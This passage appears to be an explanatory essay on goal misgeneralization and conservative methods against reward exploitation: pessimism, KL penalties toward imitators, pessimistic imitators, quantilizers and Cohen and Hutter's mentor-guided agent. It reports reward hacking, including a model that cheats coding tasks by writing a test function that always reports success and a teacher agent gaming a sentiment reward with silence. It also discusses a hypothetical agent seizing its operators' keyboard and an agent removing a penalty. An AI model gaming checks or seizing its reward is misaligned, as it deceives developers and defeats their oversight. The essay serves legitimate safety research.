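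A critic's mistake is an error of fact, which the outcomes of the agent's actions can correct. A delivery robot that overrates turning back needs only one trial to correct its estimate, because the outcome is immediate and always the same. A shortcut that fails one time in ten would take more trials, and a robot that misjudges a flight of stairs may not get a second trial.

Errors in the goal differ from errors in value estimates. If the designers specify the wrong reward, every trial reinforces the error. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the standard example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, but its training also fit the goal of moving right.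 When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

An agent that pursues the wrong goal can still be competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tried a formal test of whether a policy behaves like a goal-directed agent. In a small maze, the test classified two policies as goal-directed, one that could find the goal anywhere and one that kept going to the wrong place after the goal moved. It rejected a third policy, whose skills had failed to generalize. Measuring competence alone would therefore miss the problem. The paper also notes that a goal could misgeneralize even if the critic had learned the true value function, so repairing the critic would not be enough.

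*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) tests whether interaction corrects such an error. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to visit colored locations in the right order. During training it often had an expert partner, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then paired it with an "anti-expert" that visited the locations in the worst possible order. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included its past rewards, which were evidence that it was going to the wrong places.

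More training with the anti-expert would probably have changed the agent's behavior, because the reward was correct. Interaction therefore doesn't correct a wrong learned goal unless a correct signal from outside that goal also changes the agent. When the reward itself is wrong, the agent's experience contains no such signal, so someone has to notice the error.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. Improving the world model should reduce incompetent behavior in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model also makes the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

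In one respect, a wrong reward function is easier to deal with than a wrong critic. Bootstrapping can make a critic's small errors grow, as in the button example, but a reward function that overrates an action by 0.5 still overrates it by 0.5 after a million updates. The false reward still adds up over a long task, however, and Ostrovski and colleagues found that occasional overestimates could ruin a policy even without bootstrapping.

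### Pessimism without uncertainty

An uncertainty penalty works to the extent that the agent is uncertain where it is wrong. The CoinRun agent had no reason to be uncertain about its goal, because "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every training level. Several agents trained the same way might all learn to go right, and their agreement would look like evidence that they had learned the correct goal.

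In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for usable signs of uncertainty in this setting. They let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help and compared rules for when to ask. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but rules based on the agent's internal state led it to ask only after it had made mistakes. Further analysis suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, a penalty computed from that state could not have reflected the coin's importance.

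*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* mentions an alternative, which is to build agents that remain uncertain among several possible goals instead of settling on one. An agent could then apply pessimism across those goals. For example, a CoinRun agent might consider both reaching the coin and reaching the right end of the level plausible goals when the coin is at the left end.

| Plan | Score if the goal is to go right | Score if the goal is the coin | Lower score |
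|---|---|---|---|
| Run straight to the right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the coin and stop | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Take the coin, then run right | 9 | 10 | 9 |

An agent that maximizes the lower score takes the coin and then runs right, which is acceptable under both goals. This works only if such a plan is available. If the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, only the first two plans would remain. Both have a lower score of 0, so pessimism would give no reason to prefer either.

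*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which pessimism fails. Its pessimistic rule gives each answer the lowest reward that any plausible reward function assigns it. In this case every candidate gets 0, so the rule cannot pick out a good answer. For a different family of reward functions in the same paper, the rule succeeds when it can compare enough candidate answers.

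### Staying close to an imitator

A behavior constraint requires only a reference policy that behaves acceptably. The agent doesn't have to be uncertain about its goal, so in principle the constraint can contain an agent that is confidently wrong about what it should pursue. The KL penalty used with language models is one such constraint. However, its reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate trusted people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that using an imitator in place of those people can defeat the constraint.

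An agent can have a small KL divergence from a good imitator of trusted people and still have a large divergence from the people themselves, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality as ordinary distance does. Suppose the people never press a certain button, and the imitator presses it 0.5% of the time. The imitator is a good one, since the people's KL divergence from it is only about 0.005. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes presses the button and they never do.

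An agent that seeks reward can also make the imitator's rare behavior common. If the imitator produces some sequence of actions once in 22,000 attempts, an agent that always produces it has a KL divergence from the imitator of about 10 nats (ln 22,000). That may be a small penalty if it applies once and the sequence is very long.

Cohen and colleagues prove that such bargains exist for an idealized imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, with more initial weight on hypotheses that take shorter programs to describe. The proof runs roughly as follows:

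1. Take any hypothesis about the people, and pick a simple event that has never happened.
2. Construct a twin hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts a policy that collects nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The twin's program is only slightly longer, because it adds a description of the event, a description of the reward and a search for a good policy. If the addition took 20 bits, the twin would start with about a millionth of the original's weight.
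4. The data cannot change this ratio, because both hypotheses have made identical predictions so far.
5. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy a weight of about one in a million. The agent can adopt that policy for about 14 nats in total, however long it continues.

Twenty bits is only an illustration, but the number of bits needed does not depend on how much the imitator has seen of the people or on how carefully they behaved. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

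Changing the distance measure does not help. With a limit on total variation distance, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the reference policy perfectly imitates the trusted people. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that the reference policy never takes.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student in a conversation, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent's reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. They gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode, because a constant penalty per token either stopped the agent from learning or became irrelevant once the agent found a high-reward strategy.

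The profitable strategy was to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a silent exchange collected reward steadily. The agents spent much of their budget early in the episode to establish the silence, after which continuing it cost little. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts from the different teachers:

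| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The agent therefore probably diverged by more than 10 nats from the people whose text trained Mixtral, though by at most 10 from Mixtral. When episodes were made longer on the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so a low average divergence per token can be misleading.

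The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can redirect an imitator, with little penalty, into simple behavior that the imitated people would hardly ever show. It doesn't show that near-optimal behavior is generally simple, which the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes an imitator that nobody can build. The behavior in the experiment, a teacher staying silent, is far from catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

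### An imitator that abstains

The proposed remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the trusted people assigns to it, rather than an average over all hypotheses. If one hypothesis gives three actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the lowest values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the imitator asks a person for help instead of acting. PEPO, the pessimistic version of DPO, also takes the lowest probability from several policies, but it rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, so it always answers.

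If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator is never more likely than they are to take an action. An agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the people, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from them. The imitator gives probability 0 to any action the people would never take, so the limit still rules that action out. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

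The imitator can ask for help often at first, but the probability of asking tends to 0 over time. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a realistic model. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. Reward model ensembles have already failed because their members made the same mistake. The constraint would also stop the agent from using good strategies that no person would try.

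### Recent tests on language models

Limits tight enough to stop an exploit can also stop learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model trained on programming tasks that it could cheat by defining its own test function, one that always reports success. Without a penalty, the model gave a wrong solution and cheated in 49.8% of responses under the instructions used in training. A strong enough KL penalty reduced the rate to 0, but accuracy was then between 38.9% and 42.0%, depending on the instructions, compared with 37.3% to 43.3% for the untrained model, so the penalty had worked largely by preventing useful change.

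Cohen and colleagues' agent had too loose a limit, and this one's was too tight. The tasks differ, so a good limit may exist for each, but the results show why a developer could have trouble finding one.

Instead of penalizing distance, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards regions where the reward model is accurate. The paper gives a theoretical link between that accuracy and how flat the objective is around the final policy, so its method penalizes large gradients. The method outperformed a KL penalty across a range of experiments, including math tasks where the policy could otherwise exploit a language model judge. The pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues also performed well without a KL penalty.

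*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling and borrows from random network distillation, which trains a network to match the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs and uses its errors on new inputs to estimate how unfamiliar they are. The paper proves that its method improves on ordinary best-of-n in a simplified model that is not meant to be a realistic account of language or reward models.

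These tests all concern flaws in a reward that the developers supply, so the CoinRun study by Trinh and colleagues remains the closer test of agents that learn a wrong goal of their own.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as what a person would be likely to do, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction *q* instead of choosing the best one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in work that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015).

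Any action's probability can rise by a factor of at most 1/q, because the quantilizer keeps the base distribution's relative probabilities within the top fraction. If harm is a cost that is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the base distribution / q

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer causes at most 100 times as much harm on average as its base distribution. If the base distribution is human decisions, and people cause a disaster in 1 decision out of 100,000, the quantilizer causes one in at most 1 out of 1,000. If people cause a disaster in 1 decision out of 50, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

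The guarantee holds no matter how much the utility function overrates an action, and it does not require locating the errors. Consider again the reference policy that gives a worthless answer 0.1% of the time, with a reward model that wrongly scores that answer 10 and every other answer 3.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Probability of the worthless answer |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% |
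| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 10% |
| KL penalty with λ = 1 | 52% |
| Always the answer with the highest score plus log-probability | 100%, if the likeliest other answer has probability 0.5 |

If the wrong score were 20 instead of 10, the KL-penalized policy would give the worthless answer almost every time, while the quantilizer would still give it 10% of the time. The forum post *when to use quantilization* emphasizes the danger in the last row, where an agent adds a penalty for unusual actions to its reward but then takes the single highest-scoring action, which can still be disastrous. Many offline RL methods with deterministic policies work this way.

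According to the post, the guarantee is the best available under two assumptions: the utility function can miss harms but not benefits, and the base distribution causes only limited hidden harm. When the possible losses are bounded, plain optimization may be better. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might make rare but enormously beneficial actions even rarer. The post describes it as an open question whether important real tasks meet the two assumptions.

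Repeated decisions also weaken the protection, because small risks add up over a long task, as they do with best-of-N sampling. Choosing a whole plan at once would keep the factor at 100, but someone would then have to specify a sensible distribution over whole plans. MIRI acknowledges the weakness in repeated settings and notes that the protection depends entirely on the choice of base distribution.

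### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that can outgrow the person it learns from. It considers many models of the world, each of which predicts both observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. Take the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
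2. Find the plan whose worst expected reward under any of those models is highest.
3. Estimate how well the mentor would do, using a model of the world and a model of the mentor drawn at random according to their probabilities.
4. Let the mentor act if the mentor's estimated value exceeds the plan's by more than a random margin, or if the plan's worst-case value is 0. Otherwise, follow the plan.

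"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that a pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor to act for it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to 0. It also proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, unless the mentor causes it first.

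This last proof uses the same kind of twin model as the argument against ordinary imitators, but with the opposite effect. For any unprecedented event, there is a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against this model. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set the agent considers, so every plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0.

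The chance that the agent ever breaks the rule for a given event is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's initial probability. If that probability is one in 10,000, β = 0.95 gives no guarantee, and limiting the risk to 1% requires β = 0.999999. The designers need to trust the mentor not to cause the event, but they do not need to be able to describe it.

Cohen and Hutter's agent may also be uncertain about what determines its reward. Suppose it assigns 97% probability to a model in which its reward is whatever number appears at its operators' keyboard, and 3% to one in which its reward is how satisfied the operators are. Good work is worth 0.7 under both models. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the first and 0.05 under the second. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first model and seizes the keyboard. With β = 0.99, it considers both and does good work. Cohen and Hutter's general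 argument is informal, and they urge readers to take the worry about such seizures more seriously than the reassurance that pessimism can prevent them.

These results assume that the true world is among the models the agent considers, and nobody can compute the agent's choices except in very simple settings. The guarantees about matching the mentor's reward and asking for help less often hold only in the long run, but the guarantee about unprecedented events covers the agent's whole lifetime. The agent would also avoid beneficial events that have never happened, such as a cure for a disease, unless the mentor brought them about.

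### Who applies the penalty

In offline RL, the designer writes the penalty into the training objective. A more capable agent might do its own planning towards a learned goal, which raises the question of whether it would apply a similar penalty.

An agent that optimizes a learned objective would have good reason to be pessimistic about facts. If an overrated plan fails, the agent gets less of what it pursues, so an agent that understood the optimizer's curse would discount suspiciously good estimates. The same reasoning doesn't support pessimism about its goal. If the designers wanted an agent to collect a coin but it learned to go right, running past the coin is not a mistake by its own objective. A penalty for departing from what the designers wanted would only hinder it, so it might have a reason to remove the penalty.

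The exception is an agent whose goal depends on something it doesn't yet know, such as what would satisfy its operators. Such an agent is uncertain about its goal because it is uncertain about a fact, so being cautious helps it achieve that goal. Cohen and Hutter's agent is of this kind because its models of the world include its reward. The difficulty is then to train an agent that pursues the right unknown quantity and doesn't become certain of the wrong one.

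### Is it a mistake to maximize a grader's output?

Some alignment researchers think that better penalties address the wrong problem. They object to designs in which one part of a system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the system aims only for a high grade. A delivery robot built this way would search for plans that its grader rates as excellent deliveries, so a plan that fooled the grader would fully achieve its aim. A more capable robot would find more such plans. Making the grader smarter would set the two parts against each other, and the designers would need the grader to catch every misleading plan.

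On this view, the robot should care about delivering parcels, not about grades. It could still overrate a plan by accident, but it would have no reason to look for plans that mislead it, since those plans deliver no parcels. It would also consider a handful of sensible plans instead of every possible one, which would keep the optimizer's curse mild. Proponents are also skeptical of quantilizers because they doubt that anyone can specify a base distribution over plans whose top fraction mostly does what the designers want.

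One critic replied that this is an objection to simple, fixed graders that judge only consequences and face an enormous range of plans. A grader could consist of many learned patterns, including some that mark a plan as suspicious, and it might keep working even if some of them were wrong. The critic also argued that the conflict remains when the agent has direct goals, because the robot would pursue delivery as it understands it. If that differs from what the designers mean, they would regard a plan that seems ingenious by the robot's standards as an exploit. The critic seems right about this, because a robot with a slightly wrong concept of delivery also has an error of goal.

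The two sides later traced much of their disagreement to unclear wording. The narrower claim is that the mistake is making the grade the agent's main or only goal, and that an agent may use grades to choose among a few plans.

Offline RL gives some support to limiting the search for high-scoring actions. Implicit Q-learning performs well without evaluating its critic on unrecorded actions. It still uses a critic to evaluate the recorded ones, so its success is not an argument against learned evaluators in general. These experiments also don't settle what a trained agent pursues. A policy network trained to raise a critic's score need not itself search for high scores, and it can learn to pursue something other than what training rewarded. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for reaching coins but learned to run to the right.
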